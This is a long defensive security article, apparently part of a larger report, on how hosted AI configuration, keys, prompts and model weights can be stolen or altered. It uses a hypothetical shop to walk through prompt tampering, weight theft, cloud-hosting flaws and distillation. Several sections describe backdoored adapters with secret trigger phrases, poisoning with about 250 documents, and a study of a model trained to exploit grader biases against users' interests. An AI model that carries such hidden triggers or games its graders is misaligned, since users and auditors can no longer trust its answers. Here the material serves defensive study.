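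In March 2026 CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, reported that an outsider could have changed prompts in Lilli, an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how CodeWall's AI agent broke in. Part of Lilli's API accepted requests without a login, and one of these open routes treated some of the text in a request as part of a database command. This let the agent read and write to Lilli's live database.

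Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as its users' chats. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single command, for example to distort financial advice or remove safety rules, but it does not claim to have changed any. CodeWall told McKinsey about the flaws on March 1, and McKinsey closed the open routes the next day. McKinsey said its investigation found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without permission had accessed client data.

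CodeWall has an interest in making the discovery sound important. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, notes that outsiders can't retrace each step because CodeWall did not publish its exact requests. Later summaries have also overstated the findings. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* refers to "95 writable system prompts", but in its own account CodeWall lists 95 exposed prompts and model configurations that its agent found outside the database, and doesn't say how many of the prompts an attacker could have changed.

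CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs. However, a database can record every edit, and a console can keep earlier versions of each prompt. The claim is true if nobody has switched on these records or if the intruder can delete them.

McKinsey ran Lilli for its own staff, so this was not a breach of a vendor-hosted console. The same access that exposed the chats also allowed changes to the prompts. A similar weakness in a vendor's console could let one intruder edit the prompts of many companies.

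### Pellam's configuration, copied and altered

Suppose an intruder copies Pellam's whole configuration, including the system prompt, the access policy, and the keys to the fallback model provider and the order database. The intruder sells the model key, and the buyer runs up charges of about $1,700 an hour, the same rate as in the Mexican case. The intruder also uses the database key to download shoppers' addresses. The intruder learns from the prompt that the assistant approves refunds of up to $50 without a photo, and files several false claims for $49 each.

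Pellam will probably notice the model charges first, because they are far above normal. It may not discover the other losses until it investigates. It cancels both keys and changes the refund rule, but it can't recover the addresses.

Now suppose the intruder changes one line of the prompt instead of copying it. The old line says that Pellam pays refunds to the card used for the order. The new one tells shoppers to enter their card details on a page the intruder controls. If 300 shoppers a week ask for refunds, 5% of them enter their details and each loses $400, the intruder takes $6,000 a week.

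| Time until Pellam notices | Charges on the copied model key | Shoppers' losses from the altered line |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $20,500 | $430 |
| 2 days | $82,000 | $1,700 |
| 8 weeks | Over $2 million, but very unlikely to go unnoticed | $48,000 |

The altered line does less damage per day, but it could easily last much longer because Pellam's model use and spending remain normal, the assistant stays polite, and most shoppers who see the false instruction don't act on it. The first sign may be a complaint from a shopper whose bank has found a strange payment, and the shopper may not connect the payment with a chat several weeks earlier.

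However, Pellam can find the altered line by comparing the stored prompt with a trusted copy. This comparison can't detect theft, because copying a prompt doesn't change it. If the intruder never uses the stolen copy and the vendor doesn't notice the theft, Pellam may never learn about it.

Restoring the line takes a minute, but Pellam then has to find the shoppers who received the false instruction. If the alteration lasted eight weeks and Pellam relies on records that the vendor deletes after 30 days, almost half of the relevant chats are gone. Under zero data retention, the vendor may have none of them, so Pellam needs its own records to find out whom the altered prompt harmed. Pellam also has to check its other prompts, access policy and list of accounts, since an intruder who could change one line may have changed something else.

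## How do model weights differ from configuration data?

Pellam could repair most of the damage to its configuration within hours, by cancelling keys and restoring a line of its prompt. It would have no such remedy if the intruder had copied its fine-tuned model. Weights also differ from configuration data in size and in how people can use, read and protect them:

| Property | Configuration data | Model weights |
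|---|---|---|
| Can the owner undo a theft? | Yes for secrets, only partly for prompts and policies | No |
| How large is it? | Usually a few kilobytes | About 100 megabytes for some adapters, over a terabyte for the largest models |
| Is it valuable alone? | A working key is, but a prompt or policy is mostly useful alongside other items | A complete model is, but an adapter needs its base model |
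| Can people read it? | Yes | No, they have to run the model to see what it does |
| Does the system have to decrypt it for use? | Yes, often only briefly | Yes, for as long as the model runs |
| Does it contain other people's data? | Rarely, if the owner keeps such data out of prompts | Possibly, as memorised training text |

### Why nobody can rotate weights

Rotating a stolen secret works because another system checks the secret and rejects it once the owner has cancelled it. A thief can run stolen weights on a machine with suitable processors without any other system's approval. If Pellam trains a replacement model, the thief still has a working copy of the old one.

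RAND, a US research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use them. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a model. At that price, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending as much as the training cost.

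The thief also escapes the owner's supervision. A company that hosts its own model can block an abusive customer, limit each customer's usage and fix a fault for everyone at once. Its filters for questions and answers usually run as separate programs, so a thief who copies only the weights can run the model without them. The model may still refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to, but the thief can remove that behavior with further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls attempts to build in more durable ones promising but not yet robust. Both discuss published models, but a thief has the same kind of files and can change them just as freely.

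This matters little for a furniture assistant but a great deal for a model that could help someone break into computers, because the developer may have judged such a model safe to offer only with those safeguards and supervision.

Thieves can also use a stolen model to practice attacks. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an interview with two of the researchers behind RAND's report, gives the example of a bank's fraud-detection model, which criminals could study to learn what it misses. Someone with Pellam's model could try thousands of refund requests on their own computer until one worked, and Pellam's logs would show only the final attempt. Retraining does help here, since a wording that fools the old model may fail on the new one.

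RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about a language model from Meta, which appeared online in March 2023, and one from Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked the model, and that the leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider watermarks in weights cheap and reasonably robust. A watermark may help an owner trace a leak or win a lawsuit, but it does not stop others from running the copy.

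### How size slows a thief down

A large model takes time to copy. Mistral says that Mistral Large 4, which it introduced in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters (weights). At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Copying them takes 14 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and almost ten days at 10 megabits a second.

Adapters are much smaller. Suppose Pellam trains one for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 80 layers, which represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Each layer has four attention matrices, which the model uses to relate parts of a text to each other. Two are 8,192 by 8,192. The other two are narrower because they serve eight attention heads (units that work in parallel) instead of 64. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026)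 lists 128 numbers per head for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which matches 8,192 divided by 64. The narrower matrices are therefore 8,192 by 1,024 (eight heads times 128 numbers).

A rank-16 adapter, meaning one with an inner dimension of 16, adds 16 numbers for each row and each column of a matrix:

- Each of the two larger matrices needs 16 × (8,192 + 8,192), or 262,144 numbers.
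- Each of the two narrower ones needs 16 × (8,192 + 1,024), or 147,456.
- All four together need 819,200 per layer, or about 65.5 million across 80 layers.

At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up 131 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the full model.

| Item | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt of 3,000 words | About 18 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second |
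| Rank-16 adapter for Llama 3 70B | 131 megabytes | 0.1 seconds | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| Llama 3 70B, at two bytes per parameter | 140 gigabytes | Just under 2 minutes | 31 hours |
| Mistral Large 4, at one byte per parameter | 1.05 terabytes | 14 minutes | 9.7 days |

On a fast connection, size hardly protects even the largest of these models, since few companies could investigate an alert and respond in 14 minutes. Size helps more when the vendor limits how much data can leave its machines. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, however they broke in. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying Mistral Large 4 would take at least 105 days and the full Llama model at least 14 days, and the vendor would have that long to notice. Pellam's adapter is so small that a thief could copy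 it 76 times in one day under the same limit.

A tighter limit would not solve this. To delay the theft of the adapter by a week, the vendor would have to keep all outgoing traffic below about 19 megabytes a day, or roughly 10,000 answers of 300 words, shared among thousands of customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers. Ordinary text compresses more easily than weights do, so the vendor could then lower the limit without cutting customers off. A terabyte-sized model would take longer to steal, but even a much lower limit would let an adapter out within days or weeks. Limits on outgoing traffic therefore work for large models but not for adapters, which need protection when someone asks to read the file.

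Large models can also be copied faster than their times suggest, because their parameters don't always need a full byte each. A version of Mistral Large 4 with four bits per parameter takes up about 610 gigabytes (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*). Copying it would take less than six days at the slower speed. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could compress a model far more than vendors do in normal use, cutting the copying time from months to days.

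### Reading and decrypting

Pellam's staff can open a system prompt and see that it now sends shoppers to a strange payment page. They can't check weights this way, because no one can tell from the numbers whether the model will approve a refund. A digital fingerprint would show that the file had changed, but Pellam would have to test the model's answers to find out what the change does. The test might not include the one question that triggers the new behaviour.

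A thief can read a stolen prompt in a few minutes but has to run a stolen model to find out what it is good for. The need to run the model probably deters casual thieves more than those who set out to steal a particular model.

A program has to decrypt both configuration data and model weights to use them, but the weights usually stay decrypted longer. Pellam's assistant needs the database key only when it looks up an order. The weights stay decrypted in the memory of every machine that runs the model, all day if shoppers keep asking questions. An intruder with deep access to one of those machines therefore has plenty of time to find them.

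Fewer people need to see model weights than configuration data. Staff edit prompts and permissions regularly, so a console has to display them. RAND notes that most uses of weights don't require unrestricted access to the whole file. A vendor can therefore keep the weights behind an interface that returns answers but doesn't allow downloads.

### Personal data in the weights

During training, a model adjusts its weights to predict the next token in each text. For most text, it does this by learning general patterns, such as how a polite reply usually begins. But if one shopper's address appears in 50 support chats, the model may memorise the address instead. Someone who later gives the model the start of that address might get the rest.

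Carlini and colleagues showed this in 2021 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated a large amount of text, picked 1,800 passages that seemed likely to be copies, and confirmed that the model had memorised 604 of them. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. Carlini and others later found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages that appear more often in the training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200. OpenAI had trained the model to behave as a helpful assistant, which had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

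These studies covered models trained on huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, so their figures don't show how much Pellam's adapter would memorise. Fine-tuning on a small set of chats could lead to more memorisation, especially if the training program repeats the same chats several times. An adapter's small size doesn't rule out memorisation either. A list of 20,000 addresses, at 60 characters each, takes up 1.2 megabytes, less than 1% of a 131-megabyte adapter. This shows only that the addresses would fit, and Pellam would have to test the model to find out whether it can reproduce them.

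A thief who has the weights can search them for memorised text without usage limits or monitoring. The owner can't fully delete that text. If a shopper asks Pellam to erase her details, Pellam can remove her chats from the dataset straight away, but the model may still contain parts of them until Pellam retrains it, and a stolen copy may keep them permanently.

European regulators have had to decide whether this makes the weights themselves personal data, and therefore subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a large language model does not store personal data, because it contains only word fragments and the mathematical relationships between them. In this view, the law can still apply to the training data and the model's output. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national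 regulators, rejected such a general answer and said that regulators have to judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting people's data out of it is insignificant, whether by direct extraction or by asking the model questions. The assessment should also consider outsiders who gain access that the owner did not intend.

The Board's approach fits the experiments better, since some models clearly reproduce personal details and others may not. But it is harder for a small company to apply. Pellam would need to try to extract shoppers' details from its own model, and even if it found none, a more skilled attacker might. If Pellam fine-tuned the model on unedited chats, it is safer to assume that the weights contain personal data. Stealing the model could then be a breach of shoppers' data, even if the thief never accessed the original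 chats.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

A thief has little reason to steal a model if an equally good one is free. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the best open-weight models tend to lag behind the best closed ones by only several months. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on October 29, 2026. Anyone can now download this trillion-parameter model, although selling access to it as a service requires an agreement with Mistral.

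The value of a stolen model therefore depends on how far ahead of free models it is and how long it stays ahead. Suppose a closed model's lead is worth $1 million a month to a thief at first and falls steadily to zero over six months. A thief who could use the model immediately would gain $3 million. One who needed two months to copy it and find hardware would gain only about $1.3 million. Hardware is an obstacle for the largest models. Lautier reports that Mistral recommends four data-centre processors to run even the four-bit version of Mistral Large 4.

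*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a second RAND report, gives another reason for the fall in value. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued and computing prices stayed the same, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $35 million after one year and $12.5 million after two.

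But the best closed models can still be well ahead of open-weight models when a thief takes them. Mistral published a blind comparison of models' answers to coding tasks. Graders preferred Mistral Large 4 to three other open-weight models, but chose it over Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, only 22% of the time. Mistral had no reason to exaggerate that gap. Even after two years, $12.5 million would be a lot to spend on something a thief could copy.

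The weights' loss of value also doesn't protect people whose personal details they contain, since a home address may stay correct for decades. If a model can do serious harm, the months before free models catch up may be the most dangerous, because defenders have not yet had time to prepare.

The adapter in Pellam's model mostly adds knowledge of the shop's products, prices and return rules, so the model would lose its value as those change. A rival shop would gain little from it even while that knowledge was current. The main reason to protect the model is the personal data it may have memorised.

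An adapter works only with its base model. This protects a customer who has fine-tuned a closed model, because a thief would also have to break into the developer's systems to use the stolen adapter. An open-weight base makes the theft easier, since the thief can download the 140-gigabyte base elsewhere and copy only the 131-megabyte adapter from the vendor.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

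Thieves can sometimes copy a model's behaviour without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenCode and CommandCode said their intruders were attempting this. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes distillation as a way to extract proprietary capabilities through an API without permission. Companies also use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

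Researchers have copied simple models in a similar way since 2016. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces their progress from small statistical models to image classifiers, translation systems and, in 2024, part of the weights of commercial large language models. Brown and colleagues describe the 2024 result as recovering a model's exact final layer. That layer alone is not enough to run a model with dozens of layers.

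Protecting the weights file still has value even if anyone can copy a model by questioning it. Brown and colleagues say that models copied this way, through distillation, typically perform significantly below the original. A distilled model also has different weights, so it will not reproduce every mistake and memorised passage of the original, and it is less reliable for practising an attack.

The owner also has a chance to notice the thief, who has to send every question to the owner's service. The service can limit the number of requests and look for accounts that work together. At six cents a call, the rate in the two cases that Wiz traced, 100,000 answers would cost the thief about $6,000, unless the thief used someone else's key. After someone copies the weights, further use costs the owner nothing and leaves no trace in its logs.

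It is unclear how well technical defences against distillation work. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* criticises earlier tests for assuming an attacker who does nothing more than ask each question once and train on the answers. Real attackers can be more persistent, so the tests may overstate how well the defences work.

Distillation is a bigger threat to narrow models than to broad ones. Pellam's assistant answers a few hundred kinds of question about deliveries and returns, and a competitor could cover most of them with a few thousand requests. Keeping Pellam's weights secret would do little to stop a competitor from building a similar-sounding assistant. A general model can do far more than anyone could sample in a few thousand requests, so its developer has much more to gain from keeping the weights secret.

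### Prompts and methods, between secrets and weights

A system prompt is as easy to copy as a password, but its owner can't revoke it. The same is true of methods for training or running models better, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. They define these as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. New prompt formats are included. Pellam's instruction to be polite about late deliveries would not qualify, but a prompt that makes a model much better at reading medical records might.

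Insights lack what the report calls a "size defense". Limits on outgoing traffic can delay the transfer of a terabyte for months, but they would not stop a conversation. Someone can explain a new prompt format in a few sentences, and some of the most important ideas in AI could leak in a phone call. RAND's protection levels for weights keep them off laptops from the second level up, but a company can't similarly restrict ideas that its researchers remember.

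Stolen weights give a thief one working model, which will go out of date. Stealing a better training method could improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has enough computing power, data and engineers to build models. A stolen prompt is much easier to use, because a competitor can paste it into an assistant the same day. However, it may be less useful with the next model if the company wrote it around the quirks of the current one.

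| Item | Small enough to leave unnoticed? | Can the owner cancel it? | What a thief needs to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Yes | Yes | Nothing more |
| System prompt | Yes | No, although the owner can change the rules it describes | A suitable model |
| Training method | Often | No | Computing power, data and skilled engineers |
| Large model's weights | No, if the vendor limits outgoing traffic | No | Suitable hardware and the architecture |

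A method can also stop being secret without a theft if another team discovers it independently. Outsiders can sometimes work out a method by watching what a product does, just as they can recover parts of a prompt by questioning the assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise companies to consider how long an idea is likely to stay valuable before deciding how much to spend protecting it.

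Their main recommendation is to divide sensitive knowledge so that few people know all of it. They base this on a review of earlier research and the judgments of 20 experts, most of whom were security specialists and only one of whom specialised in AI research. The experts agreed on the principle but disagreed about whether the strictest versions were worthwhile, since researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. Pellam has too few developers to divide much knowledge between them, and its prompt doesn't justify the effort.

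## How could hosted models be copied or replaced?

A weakness in the hosting platform could let a thief copy Pellam's fine-tuned model without its passwords. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found several ways to copy or replace models on Google's and Microsoft's platforms by misusing the platforms' service accounts, storage names and links to public model libraries. They tested the attacks on their own deployments. Most of the findings come from Unit 42, whose parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks. Google has confirmed the main ones, although it disagrees with researchers about whether some are flaws.

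### Model files that contain code

A model file often contains more than the numbers that make up its weights. Many developers save models with pickle, a standard Python tool that turns a program's objects into a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and Python runs them when it opens the file. An attacker who controls the file can add other instructions. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* explains that these run before the program has checked what it is loading.

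A hosted model may also come with a container image, the package of software it runs in. If an attacker alters the image, the attacker's program will start along with the model, even if the weights are normal.

Some software libraries block a publisher's code unless the user allows it, but that safeguard can fail. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious model run code on any machine that loaded it.

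Deploying a stranger's model can therefore be as risky as installing a stranger's program. The damage the program can do depends largely on the account it runs under.

### One model that could read the others

When a customer deploys a model on Vertex AI, Google runs it in a separate project that Google manages. In its ModeLeak research, published in November 2024, Unit 42 gained control of a program inside that project by deploying a model with an altered software package. The program's service account could read the files of every other model deployed from the same customer project, but it could not change anything.

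The researchers copied ordinary machine-learning models and the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Google's console had greyed out the export button for those language models, but the service account could still copy the files from the underlying storage.

The attack would work only if someone at the victim company deployed the malicious model, which an attacker might publish in a public library. If one of Pellam's developers had tried out a malicious free translation model in the same project as the support assistant, that model could have copied the assistant's adapter. Unit 42 recommends keeping test models and live models in separate projects, which would have left the translation model with nothing valuable to copy. Google had fixed these flaws by the time the research appeared.

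### An upload that went to a stranger's storage

Google Cloud keeps files in named containers called buckets, and no two buckets can have the same name, even if they belong to different customers. When a developer uploaded a model with Google's software kit for Vertex AI, the kit first put the files in a bucket, and Google's service then collected them. If the developer did not choose a bucket, the kit generated a name from the project's ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it, so anyone who guessed the name and created the bucket first would receive the model.

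An attacker could have copied the uploaded model file or replaced it. To replace it, the attacker had to act in the roughly 2.5 seconds between the upload and when Google's service read the file. In Unit 42's test, an automated program made the swap in about 1.4 seconds. Copying had no deadline because the model was already in the attacker's storage.

Once the victim deployed the replacement model, the code in the file ran and stole the credentials of the service account it was running under. The researchers could use these credentials to read other models in the same Google-managed project, including a complete model with its trained weights. They could also list the names of all the tables in the customer's data warehouse and see who had access to them.

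This service account has the same name as the one in ModeLeak. Either Google's earlier fixes left the account with access to neighbouring models or they did not last, and Unit 42 does not say which. Closing one route to an account with excessive permissions is less useful if the account keeps those permissions and someone later finds another route.

The attack worked only if the customer had no default bucket in that region, the developer left the bucket setting blank, and the attacker knew the project's ID. New projects often have no default bucket, though established ones usually do, and project IDs are often public. Because buckets cost little to create, an attacker could have prepared many of them and waited for someone to upload a model.

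Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026. On March 31, Google released a version that added a random value to the bucket name, and on April 15 it added a check of the bucket's owner. Because the flawed code ran on customers' computers, Google could not repair it for everyone at once, and customers who still run an old version may be exposed. The Hacker News advises developers to look for old versions in test notebooks, automated jobs and training systems as well as in live services.

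Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes a similar mistake in Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for recording and comparing training runs. Its bucket names were guessable, and an outsider could have used them to steal or poison another customer's models. Google published that bulletin on February 20, 13 days before Unit 42 reported the upload flaw. Google had evidently fixed one feature and left the same kind of mistake in another.

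### A publisher's name that anyone could claim

On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of its publisher's name and a title. If the publisher deletes its account, someone else can register the publisher's name and upload a different model under the same title. Any program that requests the model by name alone will then receive the new model. Unit 42, which described the problem in 2025, calls it Model Namespace Reuse.

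The researchers looked through the Hugging Face models offered on Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and on both platforms found models whose publishers no longer existed. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned publisher names, uploaded a model containing their own code and deployed it through the platform. This gave them access to the environment running the model. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited reach, while on Azure they received whatever permissions the deployment had. They removed the code afterwards.

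When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, customers might notice because the model disappears and their programs stop working. They are less likely to notice if the publisher first transfers its models to another company, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. If someone later registers the old name, that person's model replaces the redirected one without any interruption.

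Suppose Pellam builds its assistant on a model from a small developer, and a larger company then buys the developer. Pellam's program still requests the model by its old name, and nobody at Pellam has any reason to change it. Two years later, a stranger registers the old name, and Pellam's next deployment downloads the stranger's model.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This protects customers who deploy through Google's catalogue, but not programs that download directly from Hugging Face. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects containing names that someone could claim. A check for missing publishers could also miss a name that a stranger registers between scans, since the publisher would appear to exist again. Unit 42 says the underlying risk remains. A program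 can avoid it by requesting one exact version of a model, because a stranger's upload would not match that version's identifier.

### Agents with more access than they need

AI agents also run under service accounts, and Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that Google gave these accounts broad access by default. Unit 42 deployed an agent on Vertex AI that revealed its service account's credentials, which let the researchers read every storage bucket in the customer's project. If Pellam kept its adapters and support chats in those buckets, a malicious agent deployed only to answer questions about opening hours could have copied all of them.

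The credentials also gave access to some of Google's private software packages, although Google confirmed that the account could not alter the packages its live service uses. The credentials were also valid for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but the account lacked the extra permission needed to read anything in them.

The Hacker News (2026) reported these findings in March. Two months earlier, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of XM Cyber, another security company, had described similar problems in *Double Agent*. They found that someone with permission to update an agent could add code to it, take over its service account, and then read all its chat sessions and the project's stored files. They also found that in Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads large computing jobs over many machines, a user with a read-only "Viewer" role could take full control of the main machine and use its service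 account to change files and database tables.

These problems have no clear fix date because Google did not treat the broad permissions as a flaw. It told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended". After Unit 42's report, Google explained the accounts more clearly in its documentation and recommended that customers create their own service accounts with fewer permissions. It also changed how developers deploy agents, so the researchers' original method may no longer work.

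A small company like Pellam will probably keep the default settings, and someone who gives a colleague a "Viewer" role does not expect it to allow changes, though Google can reasonably argue that customers know best what their agents need to reach. Google now offers a safer alternative. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a developer can give each agent its own identity, which starts with only basic permissions and has credentials that stop working if a thief tries to use them elsewhere. The developer has to choose this option when creating the agent.

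### How the weaknesses combine

The four findings share several causes:

| Finding | Attacker's code runs with the model or agent | Wide default permissions | Guessable storage name | Name accepted without a proper check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModeLeak | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Upload flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, nobody checked the bucket's owner |
| Model Namespace Reuse | Yes | Less so, at least on Vertex AI | No | Yes, nobody checked the model's content |
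| Agent service accounts | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The full attack on uploads needed all four weaknesses, so removing any one of them would have reduced the damage. If the file could not run code, an attacker could have replaced the model with one that gave bad answers but could not have stolen credentials. If the service account had narrower permissions, the stolen credentials would have given access to only the one deployment.

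Comparing file sizes would also have exposed the swap. In Unit 42's test, the victim uploaded a 601-byte file, but Google's service collected a 2,945-byte one. A careful attacker could have matched the original file's size, but not its digital fingerprint. Model signing, which is based on such fingerprints, lets a program confirm who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since.

### What a replaced model can hide

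Malicious code in a model file is similar to other malicious software, and a scanner may find it. An attacker can also change the model's behaviour by altering its weights, without adding any code. A file format that stores only numbers does not prevent this, because the altered weights are also numbers.

Suppose an intruder replaces Pellam's adapter with one that works normally unless a shopper's message contains a particular odd phrase. Given that phrase, the assistant approves a refund without asking for a photo. Pellam's staff could spot such a rule if it were written in the system prompt, but not among the adapter's millions of numbers. The intruder has to keep each refund under the $200 cap but can claim many times.

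Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the rule. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in 100,000, then 1,000 random test conversations have about a 1% chance of triggering it. Pellam would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance. A secret phrase is even harder to find. Four words chosen from a list of 10,000 can form 10¹⁶ phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years.

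Investigators who can examine the model's internal workings don't have to guess. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of automatic graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send questions to the model, did not.

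A customer who uses a model through a vendor's API has much the same access as the fourth team, which did not find the planted objective. That one failure is weak evidence, since another team with the same access might have succeeded. However, the planted objective affected many ordinary answers, so a behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase could be harder to find.

Attackers may not need direct access to the weights to plant such a behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The attack was not reliable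 with 100 documents. The models were trained from scratch and the planted behaviour was crude, so the number may not apply to planting convincing false answers in a fine-tuned assistant. But the study suggests that Pellam should protect its training data from tampering as well as theft.

Someone with deep access to the hardware can change the weights while the model is running. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes a demonstration by the security company Eclypsium on an Nvidia computing platform, in which the attack took less than a minute. After the researchers changed the system's memory, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. In another test, they greatly increased a model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

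The attack also required access to a network connected to one of the special processors that help run or manage a server, and certain security settings had to be off. Nvidia said that strong memory protections can block the attack and that the scenarios were not new to the industry. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators set them up. If an attacker changes only the copy in memory, the stored file stays the same, so comparing that file with a trusted fingerprint would not reveal the attack.

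### Evidence of real attacks

All of these findings are demonstrations, and there is much less evidence that criminals have used the same methods. Unit 42 saw no real attacks that used the upload flaw, according to The Hacker News. An assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no known exploitation of the earlier flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). However, GCVE last updated that record three days after Google's announcement, which left little time for evidence of an attack to emerge.

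Criminals do attack other AI software, but usually to steal credentials, which are easier to sell than models. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat-intelligence team tracked 2,076 flaws in such software between January 2025 and August 2026, with confirmed attacks on only a handful. One of the attacked flaws was in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different model providers, and let attackers steal API keys. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) describes another case from August, in which attackers used a flaw in MLflow, a program that manages models, to steal credentials and secrets.

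Nearly a quarter of the 212 flaws disclosed in model-serving software in 2026 involved APIs that required no login or servers that outsiders could trick into sending requests. Help Net Security notes that such flaws can let attackers copy model checkpoints. The published counts probably miss many problems on hosted platforms, because cloud companies often fix flaws without giving them a public identifier. The Vertex AI upload flaw had none when The Hacker News reported it.

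In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face, a public model library. Their pickle files opened a connection to an outside computer. ReversingLabs thought the models' creators might have been testing the method, and Hugging Face removed the models. Both were new uploads and did not replace models that customers already used.

The intruders at Fireworks copied "incomplete models" in October 2026, so theft from a hosting platform has already happened. There is no comparable public evidence that anyone has secretly replaced a customer's hosted model with one that hides a harmful behaviour. But a replaced model that works normally almost all the time would not produce the huge bill that alerted many victims of key theft.

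## Which measures protect configuration data and keys?

Most known thefts from AI platforms involved keys. Pellam can protect its keys by storing fewer of them with the vendor, choosing ones that expire quickly, and limiting what each can do. Encryption stops only some thieves, and detecting unwanted edits to a prompt requires separate measures.

### Storing less, for a shorter time

Data minimisation means keeping only the data a task needs, and only for as long as it is needed. Suppose Pellam keeps two years of support chats on the platform. An intruder who gets in for one day can copy all of them. If Pellam automatically deletes chats after 30 days, the intruder gets about 4% as much. Even with this limit, an intruder who stays for two months can copy new chats as they arrive, for a total of about 90 days of chats.

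A schedule like this would have limited the damage at Cursor. Most of the agent records stolen from its shared storage were from 2025, according to Network Security Magazine, so they were at least nine months old by October 2026. Deleting records after 90 days would have removed these, perhaps including those with the credentials that the attacker used next. Blanking out the credentials before sharing the files would have been safer still, since recent records can also contain working passwords.

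Pellam can also keep its order-database key out of the console. Many platforms let a model request a lookup that the customer's own program carries out. Pellam's program would find the order using a key stored on Pellam's server and send the vendor only the delivery date. An intruder at the vendor might send false requests this way, but couldn't copy the key.

Moving keys away from the vendor helps only if their new location is secure. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 internet-facing copies of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to model providers. Of these, 294 accepted an example administrator key, which exposed the provider keys they stored. Like the earlier scans of self-hosted servers, this count is only weak evidence that carefully configured installations are insecure.

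Even a well-designed key store can cause an outage. *Incident review* (Wheatley, 2020) describes one at GoCardless, a payments company. Engineers could put secrets in but not read them out, and each application could read only its own. When an expired certificate made the store fail, almost everything that depended on it failed too, and customers had no service for 22 minutes.

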